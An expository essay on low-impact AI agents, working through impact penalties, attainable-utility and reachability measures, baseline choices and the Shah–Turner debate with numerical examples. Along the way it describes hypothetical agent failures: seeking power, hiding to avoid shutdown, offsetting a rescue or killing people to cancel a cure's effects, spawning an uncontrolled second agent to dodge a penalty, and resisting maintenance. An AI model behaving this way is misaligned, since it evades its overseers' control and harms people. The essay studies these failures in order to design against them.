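# Whether low-impact AI agents can do useful or protective work

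## What a low-impact agent is, and why it might be useless

A low-impact agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that does its task while changing as little else as possible. AI safety researchers have worked on the idea since the 2010s, as a way to limit the damage from a powerful system whose designers got its goal slightly wrong. In the usual design, the agent loses points for changing the world, or gaining power over it, more than the task requires. Critics reply that the jobs people most want such a system to do, such as curing a disease or stopping a disaster, are large changes, so a penalty heavy enough to make the agent safe may also make it useless.

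### Side effects and power

An agent here is a program that chooses actions to raise a number, its task score. It can cause harm when the score leaves out something that matters. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, gave the standard example on the podcast AXRP (2021). A robot has to cross a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The score does not account for the vase, so the robot knocks it over, although it could have gone around. The broken vase is a side effect, a change that the task did not require. Krakovna thinks many imagined AI catastrophes have the same structure. In the best-known one, a system with the goal of making paperclips turns the whole Earth into paperclips, and the loss of everything else is a side effect.

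*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) points out that ordinary orders can also go wrong once the system is powerful enough. A system told to keep spam out of an account could shut down the internet, and one told to destroy a patient's cancer cells could kill her. Adding conditions to the order, such as not to kill or imprison anyone or reduce anyone's freedom, requires somebody to think of every condition, and the list has to grow as the system's influence grows. Armstrong and Levinstein instead leave the goal crude and try to limit how much the agent changes the world while pursuing it.

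A related worry is that an agent may seek power whatever its task is, because money, computing power and freedom from being switched off help with almost any goal. The strength of this tendency is an open question. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues for a version of the claim but, apart from one formal result, does not quantify how much more likely a random agent is to choose more power over less. It adds that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be quite enough to worry about.

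Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 to use a single penalty against both problems. His *Towards a New Impact Measure* penalizes the agent for changing its attainable utility, meaning how well it could achieve various goals from its current position. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, explained in the Alignment Newsletter in March 2019 why it matters to penalize both increases and decreases. Breaking things makes goals harder to achieve, while acquiring power makes many goals easier at once, almost by definition. Penalizing increases can therefore discourage power-seeking that a penalty on decreases alone would miss.

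### A score minus a penalty

Most proposals have the agent maximise

u − wI

where u is the task score, I is a number for how much the agent's action or plan changes things, and w, the penalty weight, sets how much task score one unit of impact costs. The baseline is the situation with which designers compare the agent's effects. The null action is the action that counts as doing nothing and carries no penalty; Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, suggest an empty string of text. Armstrong and Levinstein take as their baseline a world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on, and some form of inaction is still the usual choice, according to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026).

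The subtraction protects people only if u has an upper limit. Suppose an agent earns one point per paperclip without limit, and w is 10. Seizing a continent's factories might register as an impact of one million, for a penalty of ten million points. If the factories then make a billion paperclips, the agent still gains 990 million points. A larger w only raises the number of paperclips needed to outweigh the penalty.

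If u runs from 0 to 1 and the null action scores 0, then at the same weight of 10, any plan with an impact above 0.1 has a total below zero, which is worse than doing nothing. More generally, the agent will accept no plan whose measured impact exceeds 1/w. Armstrong and Levinstein add that a score close to the maximum should be fairly easy to reach, and that the penalty should have no upper limit. These conditions constrain only *measured* impact, so a change that the measure misses adds no penalty.

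Recent work keeps the same structure. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes an agent designed to accept correction and shutdown by ranking five separate scores. A low-impact term based on Turner's measure ranks fourth, and the task reward ranks last. Nayebi's proof works only if the task reward has a limit, because the weight on the impact term must exceed a multiple of that limit. Without a limit, no finite weight would be large enough.

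The arithmetic also shows how an agent can be safe but useless. Shah, commenting on Turner's proposal, imagined a penalty of 1.01 for every action except the null action. With u capped at 1, no other action can score above −0.01, so the agent never acts. Turner's published list of conditions for an impact measure did not require that the agent get anything done, and Shah complained that this absurd penalty met every condition on the list except that the concept be a natural one.

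### Three claims inside one objection

People who call low-impact agents useless may be making any of three claims, and answering one may not answer the others.

Some think a low-impact agent might be useless because valuable results are large changes. Armstrong and Levinstein grant this about their own proposal. They write that "we want a low negative impact", but nobody can define the negative impacts ahead of time. A measure that counts change without judging it penalizes a benefit as much as a harm. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna, raised the case of an AI that finds a cure for cancer. The cure is meant to let people live longer and do things they would otherwise not have done, and all of that is change. Krakovna agreed that writing every wanted consequence into the task score would be difficult, and had no good general way to separate such consequences from side effects.

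The claim that low-impact agents are useless holds only for some tasks and some measures of impact. Filtering spam changes little by any sensible measure. A cancer cure would change patients' lives enormously, but it need not give the agent more power, so a measure based on the agent's own abilities might penalize it only slightly.

Others mean that a penalty strong enough to stop power-seeking also stops useful work. This could affect even small tasks. An agent that books flights needs a payment card and access to somebody's email, which are useful for many other things. Naiff and Goel write that the agent does nothing if w is too high and may cause large unintended effects if w is too low. Nobody has shown that there must be a usable range in between.

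Experiments with present-day agents suggest that penalising harm makes them moderately less helpful. In tests of language-model agents that do each other favours, *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports that a penalty for harming an absent team cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1% among favours set up as traps. The share of requests the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. The experimenters knew which harm they wanted to prevent and penalised exactly that. Penalising impact in general, at a weight meant to hold back a system that could seize power, is a much harder case.

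The remaining claim is that an agent rewarded for doing little will stand by while preventable harm happens. If the baseline is what would have happened without the agent, a disaster already on its way is part of the baseline, so preventing it counts as impact. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that a single low-impact AI would not aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, even if told to. The formula u − wI has no equivalent of the clause in Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics that forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction.

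This passivity is partly deliberate, which makes it hard to remove. In one of Krakovna's test environments, sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a person who will eat it. An agent that tries to keep as many options open as possible has a reason to push the sushi off the belt, because eating it removes an option. Comparing the agent's effects with what would happen if it did nothing removes that reason. Naiff and Goel similarly would not want an agent to restrain a person it merely suspects of planning a crime. Designers want an agent that lets most events take their course but stops the asteroid, and it is hard to specify that exception without saying which events are bad.

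### Shah's dilemma and Turner's reply

In a discussion with Turner about what an impact measure should achieve, Shah generalized the objection, arguing that any such measure will either depend on human values, fail to prevent some catastrophe, or prevent the AI from doing anything useful. In the newsletter, Shah described the same problem as three properties that are hard to combine: objectivity (no dependence on human values), safety and usefulness. Shah thought impact measures were clearly aimed at the first two and did little to address usefulness.

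For example, if people had cared enormously about human superiority at games, then AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, would have been a catastrophe. How could an impact measure permit AlphaGo in the actual world and forbid it in the imagined one without any information about what people value?

Turner replied that human goals are not like that. A low-impact agent could win at Go and still leave people able to beat it, for instance by switching it off. He argued that real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many kinds of goals, while harmless events do not, and that an impact measure works if people can recover from whatever the agent does. He asked critics to produce a terrible scenario with a low objective impact, and said he had yet to see one. Nor had anyone named a goal that an agent with his penalty could not reach. The penalty ruled out certain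 methods, so a goal would be unreachable only if no other method existed.

Wei Dai, another participant, proposed the goal of never causing an instance of extreme suffering, even inside a computer simulation. This was the kind of goal that Turner doubted, and a single failure would make it permanently unachievable. Turner agreed that his measure did not address suffering inside an AI's own computations, but regarded that as a separate problem. Shah tentatively suggested that Turner's agent could not design a robot to care for the elderly both well and safely, since people might learn from the design how to build something dangerous.

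Neither side proved its case. Shah described the dilemma as a belief rather than a theorem, and Turner warned that "I don't see how to do it" is easily mistaken for "it can't be done". Shah then asked only that anyone proposing an impact measure explain why the argument fails for it. That seems the right demand, since the penalty of 1.01 shows that making an agent safe does not automatically make it useful.

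The dilemma is also less severe than it seems, because an impact measure can depend on human values to different degrees. Krakovna agrees with Shah that a useful measure with no human values in it is probably impossible, but doesn't see this as much of a problem. The measure can include some information about preferences, for example as weights on the options it protects. Naiff and Goel argue that people agree about impact far more than about value. Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland a high-impact event. Mistakes about impact are also less harmful, at least in one direction, because an agent that overestimates its impact only does less than it might have. Turner, however, had wanted to keep values out because an impact measure is most useful if attempts to teach an AI human values fail. The more a measure relies on such teaching, the more likely it is to fail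 when the teaching does.

### Christiano's question

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that size of impact was the right thing to measure. He wrote to Turner that people want AI systems to help them through a difficult period by designing and enforcing agreements about risky technologies, negotiating, improving institutions and building better-aligned AI. He expected a gradual failure in which AI makes the world change faster and faster, people come to depend on AI to get things done, and they lose the ability to choose where they are going. He asked what "low impact" would mean for an AI that is supposed to help in this situation, and in what sense the terrible outcomes involve more impact than the intended ones.

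Christiano allowed for one situation that suits low-impact agents. People might have the technology to transform the world quickly, agree not to use it, and then worry mainly about transforming the world by accident. He thought this scenario was coherent but quite unlikely.

Turner answered that if each agent can change the world only slightly, many such agents would at least slow things down. Low impact might also make it safe to build technical oracles, systems that only answer questions, which people could use to work on the rest of the alignment problem. He admitted that using the oracles would not, on a simple reading, be low-impact. The slowing also works only while everyone cooperates, and Turner listed as a reason for pessimism that the first person to set the penalty too weak or discard it "ends the game".

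He later went further, conceding that the criticism that low-impact AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities or better) "can't do really ambitious stuff" seemed true for the time being, with some qualifications. By then he was mostly interested in using the research to understand why agents seek power. His concession covers only ambitious work. It leaves open how much ordinary work such an agent could do, and whether people could combine many modest results into a large one.

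### What an answer has to achieve

An answer to the objection must show how an agent can complete its task, with catastrophe ruled out, without anyone having to specify all human values. Any two of these conditions are easy to meet in theory. An agent with no penalty does its task and needs no theory of value, but it may turn the Earth into paperclips. The agent penalized 1.01 for every action harms nobody but doesn't complete its task. Naiff and Goel note that an agent with a complete and correct account of human values would be both useful and safe, but researchers studied impact to avoid having to write that account.

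Shah suggested a deliberately modest standard for the first two tests. The measure should rule out every extinction scenario while still allowing most of what people already use AI for. This standard becomes harder to meet as people hand over more of their work to AI. Armstrong and Levinstein saw one reason for hope, which is that people can often say quite precisely what good they want from a powerful agent, even though they cannot list in advance all the harm it might do.

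## Deciding what counts as impact

Whether a valuable result must count as a large impact depends on what the designers measure. Some proposals measure how different the world becomes, others measure how many situations the agent can no longer bring about, and others measure how much its ability to pursue various goals changes. An agent that finds a cure for a common fatal disease and gets it to patients would receive very different scores under these measures.

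### Difference in the world

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world with millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each combination of values, v, is one possible description of the world. The agent estimates how probable each description is if people switch it on and if they don't, and its impact is the largest gap:

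I = max over v of |P(v | AI on) − P(v | AI off)|

The hope is that no system could take over the world without disturbing something on the list. (With billions of variables the probability spreads over so many descriptions that every single gap may be tiny, so a working version would probably have to add the gaps up.)

Using probabilities keeps unforeseeable effects out of the score. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and partly for that reason votes for Alice, who wins. The AI could not have predicted this, so its impact score stays low.

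There is no such allowance for a cure, because its effects are foreseeable. Suppose the list has a single variable, whether the disease kills fewer than 100,000 people next year, and the probability of that is 1% without the agent and 95% with it. Then I = 0.94. At a penalty weight of 10, the agent would lose 9.4 points for a task worth at most 1, so it does nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein also consider measuring how easily someone could later detect that the AI had been running, but this would penalize a cure too, because it is easy to detect that a disease has suddenly stopped killing people.

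So the objection holds for measures of this kind. Designers could leave health off the list, but then an epidemic would count as impact only through its effects on everything else.

Measuring physical change can also rank harms in the wrong order. Naiff and Goel describe an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth, so that the planets' orbits shift significantly within a billion years. By that measure, killing every human would be a trivial change in comparison. Turner similarly points out that rearranging stars nobody can ever reach would be a huge physical change but wouldn't matter to anyone.

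### Loss of reachable states

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, count what the agent can no longer bring about. A state is a full description of the environment at one moment. The reachability R(x; y) runs from 0 to 1 and expresses how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. If x is the state after the agent acts, x′ is the baseline state and |S| is the number of states, then

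I = (1/|S|) × the sum over all y of max(R(x′; y) − R(x; y), 0)

This is the average loss of reachability. The "max" discards gains, so a state that becomes easier to reach doesn't offset one that becomes harder to reach. Averaging over all states makes the penalty grow with the damage. A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, so it gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

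In a toy version of the disease, a patient can be well, ill or dead, and in the baseline she stays ill. There is no cure, so the agent can only reach ill and dead. We ignore how many steps it takes to reach each state.

- If the agent cures her while the disease still circulates, she can be well, fall ill again or die. The agent has lost nothing and I is 0.
- If the agent kills her, it can no longer reach the state in which she is ill, and I is 1/3.
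- If the agent eradicates the disease, she can be well or dead but never ill again, and I is also 1/3.

The measure therefore doesn't penalize curing the patient, but it penalizes eradicating the disease as much as killing her. Krakovna and colleagues suggest correcting this by weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them, perhaps using human feedback. A weight near zero on "ill" would remove almost all of the penalty for eradication, but it would also put a human preference into the measure.

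An agent penalized for irreversible effects may still do work that causes them if the reward exceeds the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. The reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through a vase do not outweigh the penalty for breaking it. A ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette however much people wanted it.

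Reachability measures tend not to penalize cures because they ignore gains in what the agent can reach. For the same reason, they do little to discourage the agent from gaining power. Money and laboratories let the agent reach more states, so acquiring them incurs no penalty unless it closes off other states. Counting gains too would address this, but Krakovna and colleagues warn that it can interfere with desirable changes more than counting losses alone.

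### Change in attainable utility

Turner's measure counts gains as well as losses. In the version that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, describe, designers supply N auxiliary goals. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but it keeps track of how well it could. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the score it could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s and from then on did its best at goal i. With ∅ for the null action, the average absolute change is

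I(s, a) = (1/N) × the sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Turner and colleagues divide by the agent's total prospects after the null action instead of by N, so that the units of the goals don't matter. They count gains as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage a factory robot from hiding when it expects people to shut it down. Hiding would improve the robot's prospects for almost every goal, compared with being off. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the same form of penalty but replace the auxiliary goals with the judgements of several overseers, such as smaller AI models.

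Turner's 2018 post includes an example small enough to work through by hand. An agent can do nothing, paint the next square red by knocking over a bucket, or enter a closet through a one-way door. Its own goal is for the square to be painted. The auxiliary goals are for the square to be painted, for the square to be unpainted, for the agent to be in the closet, and for the agent to be outside the closet. The table gives the best score the agent could still get on each goal after each action.

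| | Do nothing | Paint | Enter closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square painted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Square unpainted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent in closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent outside closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Impact (average change) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Task score | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Final score | 0 | 1/2 | −1 |

Turner divides the impact by 0.5, which is the same as setting w to 2. Painting earns 1 and is penalized 2 × 1/4, leaving 1/2. The closet earns nothing and is penalized 2 × 1/2, leaving −1. The agent therefore paints the square and then stops. Painting the square does count as impact, because an agent that wanted it unpainted could no longer get that, but the reward is larger than the penalty.

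Turner also proved a "no free attainable utility" theorem for the case where the auxiliary goals are all the goals that a computer program could score between 0 and 1. In that case, any action that changes the agent's prospects for its own goal, compared with doing nothing, also changes the agent's prospects for at least one other goal. If the action improves the agent's prospects for its own goal, it must raise the probability of some observation that scores well on that goal. Some different goal also gives that observation a high score, so the agent's prospects for that goal improve too. The same reasoning applies to actions that worsen the agent's prospects.

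Critics could cite this theorem because it means that no agent can become better placed to do its job without some impact, but it doesn't establish how large that impact must be. A change in the agent's ability to achieve one other goal is enough to satisfy the theorem, and in Turner's full version, a goal that takes a 100-bit program to express has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If designers use a short list of goals instead, the affected goal may not be on it.

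The penalty for distributing the cure depends on the list of auxiliary goals. Suppose the list has 100 goals, two of which concern the disease. Distributing the cure changes the agent's prospects for those two by 0.5 each and for the other 98 by 0.001 each, so the average change, I, is about 0.011. Buying a chain of laboratories improves its prospects for all 100 by 0.2, so I is 0.2. At a weight of 10, the penalty is 0.11 for the cure and 2 for the laboratories, against a maximum reward of 1. The agent would therefore distribute the cure but not buy the laboratories. These numbers are invented, but they show that a result can be very valuable and still have a low impact score.

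An agent could cure a disease and still count as low-impact because Turner's measure tracks the agent's abilities, not the patients'. A cure greatly changes what patients can do with their lives but may give the agent few new abilities. Turner uses the agent's ability to achieve goals as a stand-in for people's ability to achieve theirs. The measure doesn't discourage the cure because it misses the large effect on patients, but it could miss a large harm in the same way.

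### Penalizing only gains in power

In a later series of posts, Turner narrowed the penalty to gaining power. He conjectured that agents with the wrong goals tend to cause catastrophes because they seek power. If that's right, an agent with no incentive to gain power has no incentive to cause a catastrophe, and designers don't need to penalize its other effects.

Turner also replaced the auxiliary goals with the agent's own goal, to close a loophole. A clever agent could build a device that holds it back whenever it starts to pursue an auxiliary goal. Its measured abilities would then stay flat while it gained as much power as it liked for its own goal. Turner thought an agent could not do the same with its own goal without giving up what it wanted.

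In the resulting formula, V is the best score the agent could still expect on its own goal from a given state onwards, and Q(s, ∅) is what it could expect if it idled for one step and then did its best:

I(s, a) = max(V(after a) − V(after ∅), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

The numerator is the gain in the agent's future prospects, excluding immediate reward, with losses set to zero. The denominator is how much the agent loses by idling for one step. If the denominator is zero, the agent idles.

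Suppose people have given the agent a stock of medicine to hand out, and a chain of laboratories is for sale today only. If the agent idles today, it can expect a reward of 0.50 from tomorrow on. If it delivers a batch, it gets 0.10 now and can expect 0.45 later, since it has less left to deliver. If it buys the laboratories, it gets nothing now and can expect 0.80 later. Buying is the best option for its own goal, so by idling it gives up 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30.

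Delivering the batch lowers the agent's future prospects, so I is 0. Buying the laboratories raises them by 0.30, so I is 0.30/0.30 = 1. At a weight of 1, the penalty for the purchase exceeds any reward it could earn, so the agent delivers medicine instead. Because the formula penalizes gaining the means to get more results later, but not the results themselves, it can permit the agent to distribute a cure while discouraging it from acquiring laboratories and money.

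### Whether a large project needs power

Finding the cure is harder to allow for than distributing it. Almost every useful experiment makes the agent more able to find the cure, but only the last one brings any reward. Shah raised the general problem with Turner, asking how an agent could optimize for something without becoming more able to optimize for it.

Turner answered with the analogy of a factory manager whose boss asks for a lot of paperclips this month but will fire the manager if production capacity increases. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah replied that this works only because the boss has specified what is forbidden, and that even then it is unclear whether the manager may repair a broken machine, make people work longer hours or switch to a better source of steel. Shah also asked what it would mean to optimize for curing cancer without becoming more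 able to cure cancer. Turner agreed that these were good questions and still thought the idea had some merit, but put off answering them.

The formula has the same difficulty. When no available step brings an immediate reward, the impact I is the gain from the chosen step divided by the gain from the best available step. Suppose an experiment raises the agent's prospects by 0.003. If the agent could instead buy laboratories that raise them by 0.30, the experiment has an impact of only 0.01. On an ordinary day, when the experiment is the best available step, its impact is 1. A project with 100 ordinary days therefore incurs a penalty of 100w, and since the cure is worth at most 1, the agent won't begin unless w is below 0.01. But at that weight, the penalty for buying the laboratories is less than 0.01, which is too small to outweigh the gain of 0.30.

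In this example, any weight that lets the agent get the research done also lets it buy the laboratories. Krakovna predicted something like this, with the agent either doing nothing or simply optimizing its goal, depending on w. Turner was more hopeful that real tasks would leave a gap between reasonable plans and catastrophic ones.

People can reduce the penalty by giving the agent resources in advance. The penalty compares acting with idling, and a laboratory that people have already handed over is there in both cases, so using it doesn't count as a gain. The agent then has less reason to acquire money or equipment, and what remains is mostly the penalty for learning how the disease works. But if people provide the laboratory only because the agent asked for it, the request itself is penalized, because it improved the agent's prospects. People would therefore have to decide what the agent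 needs without much prompting from it.

Supplying the laboratory also creates a danger that the narrower penalty doesn't cover. Krakovna imagined an AI that designs new viruses in a synthetic biology laboratory and accidentally lets one escape, killing most or all life on Earth. The penalty applies to reading a biology textbook, because that makes the AI better at designing viruses, but not to causing the pandemic, which doesn't. She argued more broadly that pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change can all happen without anyone taking over the world.

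Turner agreed that penalizing an agent for gains in its ability to achieve its own goal was wildly inappropriate for ordinary side effects. He meant the penalty for superintelligent systems, which he thought might do most of their damage by seeking power. He was only 65% confident that, for superhuman agents, penalizing these gains is better than penalizing gains in the ability to achieve other goals, and 25% confident that some simple formula avoids catastrophe.

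Penalties on gains are also weak because they apply to only one agent's abilities. As Naiff and Goel explain, an agent can get around such a penalty by building a second agent that it does not control. The second agent could own the laboratories and pursue the cure without restraint while the first agent's measured power stays the same. A penalty on losses doesn't have this problem, because the first agent would still be penalized for losing its own abilities.

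### What the measure has to know about people

Attainable utility avoids the objection that every valuable result is a large impact only if the auxiliary goals are suitable. In the example with 100 goals, the cure incurred a small penalty because only two of them concerned the disease. If 60 had, the impact *I* would have been about 0.3, and at a weight of 10 the agent would not have treated the patients. Somebody has to choose the goals, and choosing them well takes some knowledge of what people care about.

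Turner hoped to avoid this by using random goals. Krakovna doubted that this would work in the real world, because most random goals would concern things like the positions of air molecules, and the measure would have trouble separating what people consider high-impact from what they consider low-impact. Turner replied that his measure depends on what the agent can observe and achieve, not on the state of the world. Since power helps with almost any goal, he expected the measure to detect a large gain in power even with arbitrary goals. That argument is reasonable for laboratories and money, but much weaker for harms that leave the agent's power unchanged, such as the escaped virus.

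Shah's AlphaGo example shows why some knowledge of values seems unavoidable. Turner objected that beating people at Go arguably has a tiny objective impact. Shah replied that this was the point, since an objective measure would then also permit AlphaGo in the imagined world where its victory is a catastrophe. That world differs from the real one only in human preferences.

Krakovna's test for an impact measure is whether designing it is easier than teaching an AI human values in general, and she thinks it probably is. Instead of writing down all human values, designers could choose a list of auxiliary goals that covers a broad sample of what people care about and leave the rest to generalization. She also points to a 2019 method by Shah and others that infers preferences from how people have arranged their surroundings. An intact vase in a busy room suggests that somebody has been taking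 care not to break it. But the disease is part of those surroundings too, so the method would need to distinguish things people have chosen to keep from things they have been unable to get rid of.

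## Choosing the baseline when a disaster is coming

Every measure of impact also needs a baseline, and the choice matters most when something terrible is about to happen without the agent's involvement. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in 2018:

- The starting state is the world as it was when people switched the agent on.
- Inaction from the start is the world as it would be by now if the agent had never done anything.
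- Stepwise inaction is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action, after doing everything else it has really done.

### A robot beside a failing dam

Suppose a robot's task is to plant a flower bed on high ground beside a dam. The dam will fail at noon unless someone closes a valve, and only the robot is near enough to do it. To measure impact, the designers list 100 yes-or-no facts about the valley. The impact I is the share of these facts that, in the evening, differ from the baseline.

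The flood would change 40 of the facts. The residents will change another 5 by doing everyday things like baking bread and mending fences. Planting the bed and closing the valve each change 1 fact. Locking the residents in their homes also changes 1 (the locks), but it prevents the 5 changes they would have made.

| What the robot does | Impact, compared with the starting state | Impact, compared with either form of inaction |
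|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0 |
| Plants the bed | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Plants the bed and closes the valve | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Plants the bed, closes the valve and locks the residents in | 0.03 | 0.48 |

With the starting state as the baseline and a penalty weight of 10, closing the valve saves 3.9 points, so the robot will close it even though nobody mentioned the dam. Locking the residents in saves a further 0.4 points, so the robot will do that too. The measure counts both bread and floodwater only as changes from the starting state.

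*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of behaviour interference, which means departing from the default course of events for a purpose other than the current task. The paper's test is to set the task reward to zero and check whether the agent could still do better than by following the default. The robot could do better by closing the valve, so by this definition the rescue is interference, just as locking people in is.

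Both forms of inaction put the flood into the baseline, so the robot gets no impact penalty for letting it happen. Closing the valve now adds 0.41 to the impact, for the valve itself and the 40 facts that the flood would have changed. The robot will close it only if its task score for the rescue exceeds 0.41 times the impact weight. At a weight of 10, the score must exceed 4.1, which is impossible if scores stop at 1. At a weight of 2, it must exceed 0.82. If the score covers only the flower bed, the rescue adds nothing to it, and the robot lets the dam fail at any weight above zero.

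The experiments from 2018 show why researchers nevertheless moved away from the starting state. In the sushi restaurant, Krakovna and colleagues scored agents from 0, for taking the sushi off the belt, to 1, for leaving it to the customer. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Adding a penalty on changes in reachability or attainable utility measured from the starting state lowered the score to 0. Measuring the same penalties from either inaction baseline instead gave scores close to 1.

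### Undoing the rescue

The two inaction baselines give the same result until the robot has closed the valve. Suppose it closes the valve at eleven o'clock and earns its score. If the baseline is inaction from the start, it still includes a flood at noon, so the dry valley counts against the robot for the rest of the day. The robot can cut its impact from 0.42 to 0.01 and keep its score by reopening the valve at half past eleven and letting the flood come, which is called offsetting.

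Krakovna and colleagues produced the same behaviour with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The agent was supposed to take it off and then stay put. When the baseline was inaction from the start, agents under most versions of the penalty took the vase off, collected the points and put it back on the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1, so the penalty here caused the damage it was meant to prevent. Versions that penalized only irreversible losses did not have this problem. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent incurred no penalty that it could offset by putting the vase back.

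*Low impact*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes what offsetting could mean on a larger scale. An agent told to cure cancer and otherwise change as little as possible might cure it and then kill enough people to keep the world's annual deaths at their old level. It might also alter its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had never acted.

Stepwise inaction removes this incentive because it scores each action only once, when the agent takes it. After the robot has closed the valve, the dry valley becomes the default, and reopening the valve would incur a new penalty of w × 0.41. Turner proved for his own measure that no later action can reduce the total penalty, because the total is a sum of amounts that are never negative.

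An agent can still arrange its offsetting in advance. Suppose it builds a machine that will kill one person for every cancer patient cured, and then releases the cure. If the agent stopped after building the machine, there would be no cure and the machine would kill nobody, so building it incurs little penalty. Once the machine is running, releasing the cure no longer changes the number of deaths, so that incurs little penalty too. In a milder example from Arbital, an agent painting cars pink uses nanomachines that also set up a weather-control system, so that its later work won't disturb the weather.

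To prevent such schemes, Turner suggested adding a penalty of 1.01 for any step that does not itself improve the agent's prospects for its task. This would block the killing machine, which does nothing to cure cancer, but it would also block a good deal of ordinary tidying up.

### Leaving the door open

The simplest stepwise comparison measures impact only at the moment after each action. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a moment later. By the time it hits the ground, its breaking is the default and adds no penalty. The dam rescue would also get almost no penalty, because at eleven o'clock only the valve has changed, an impact of 0.01, and from then on a dry valley is the default. But an agent that sabotaged a sound dam by opening its valve would get the same 0.01.

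Designers therefore have the agent predict two futures, one in which it takes the action and then stops, and one in which it stops right away. The table above assumes this method. The vase's fall then counts in full when the agent lets go of it.

Prediction does not help when the task itself sets a harmful effect in motion. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, strangers can get in, or the wind may knock over a vase. The stepwise agent is penalised for that predicted damage when it opens the door, whether or not it shuts the door behind it. An open door is then the default, so the agent has no reason to shut it. Similarly, an agent driving towards a red light was already penalised for the predicted collision with a pedestrian when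 it accelerated, and stopping now would probably count as a further impact.

If the baseline is inaction from the start, the agent would shut the door and stop at the light, because the vase and the pedestrian are unharmed in that baseline. This is also offsetting, but of a kind people want. Turner's extra rule would discourage it, since shutting the door doesn't help get the shopping done.

Predicting what happens if the agent stops also causes problems for tasks that are dangerous to interrupt. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent that can consider jumping but can't count on landing, because the prediction assumes it does nothing once it is in the air. In one of Turner's own tests, the agent had to get past a dog without running it over. It waited to enter the dog's path until near the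 end of its plan, when it no longer risked a penalty for pausing there.

If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. According to the 2018 paper, an agent with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, would therefore not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. A baseline of inaction from the start has the same problem if the agent took over from a human while the car was moving. Lindner and colleagues suggest having experts design a default they know is safe, such as following the road, but concede that this takes time and is not always possible.

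Krakovna prefers to go back to the baseline of inaction from the start and let the task reward prevent the bad kind of offsetting. Instead of rewarding the agent once for taking the vase off the belt, designers would reward it for as long as the vase is intact. The agent then has a reason to leave the vase alone, and the penalty still gives it a reason to shut doors. This seems a fair way to divide the work between reward and penalty, because specifying what the agent should do includes specifying which effects belong to the task.

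Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding an agent for as long as its task stays done. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of keeping the task done. Second, many tasks have no finished state to reward. Third, an agent that keeps collecting reward after it has done its job has a reason to avoid being switched off. If the robot were rewarded for every hour the valley stayed dry, it would have a reason to resist the engineers who want to open the valve for maintenance.

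Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a limited period and compares it with doing nothing over that period. The agent could then undo its own short-term effects, such as the open door. Reversing old changes is more dangerous because other people will have made decisions that depend on them. The compromise has milder versions of both baselines' weaknesses. The agent still does some unwanted offsetting within the period, and it isn't penalized for harm that appears afterward. Exempting the intended result from the penalty would also remove the agent's reason to undo it, if designers could say which consequences they intended.

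### Credit for future tasks

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues replaces the penalty with a reward for leaving the world fit for other work. On this view, breaking a vase matters because somebody may later want the agent to put flowers in it. When the agent finishes its current task, it earns an extra reward based on how quickly it could complete each possible future task. A future task that would take n steps adds γⁿ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. The paper treats every possible state of the environment as an equally likely goal for a future task.

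Used alone, this credit leads to interference with the sushi, because it rewards keeping options open. To prevent this, the designers imagine a second agent that has done nothing from the start, and give credit for a future task only once both agents could have completed it. If the idle agent would need n′ steps, and nothing in the environment is random, the total credit is

β × the sum over all future tasks i of F(i) × γ^max(nᵢ, nᵢ′)

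where F(i) is the probability of task i and β sets how much future tasks matter compared with the current one.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the future task is to fetch a tool from a shed. If the idle agent would need 10 steps, the real agent's credit is about 0.35, even if it could do the task in 5. If the real agent has blocked the path and now needs 20 steps, the credit falls to about 0.12. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, without randomness, an agent with no current task can never get more of this credit than it would by doing nothing.

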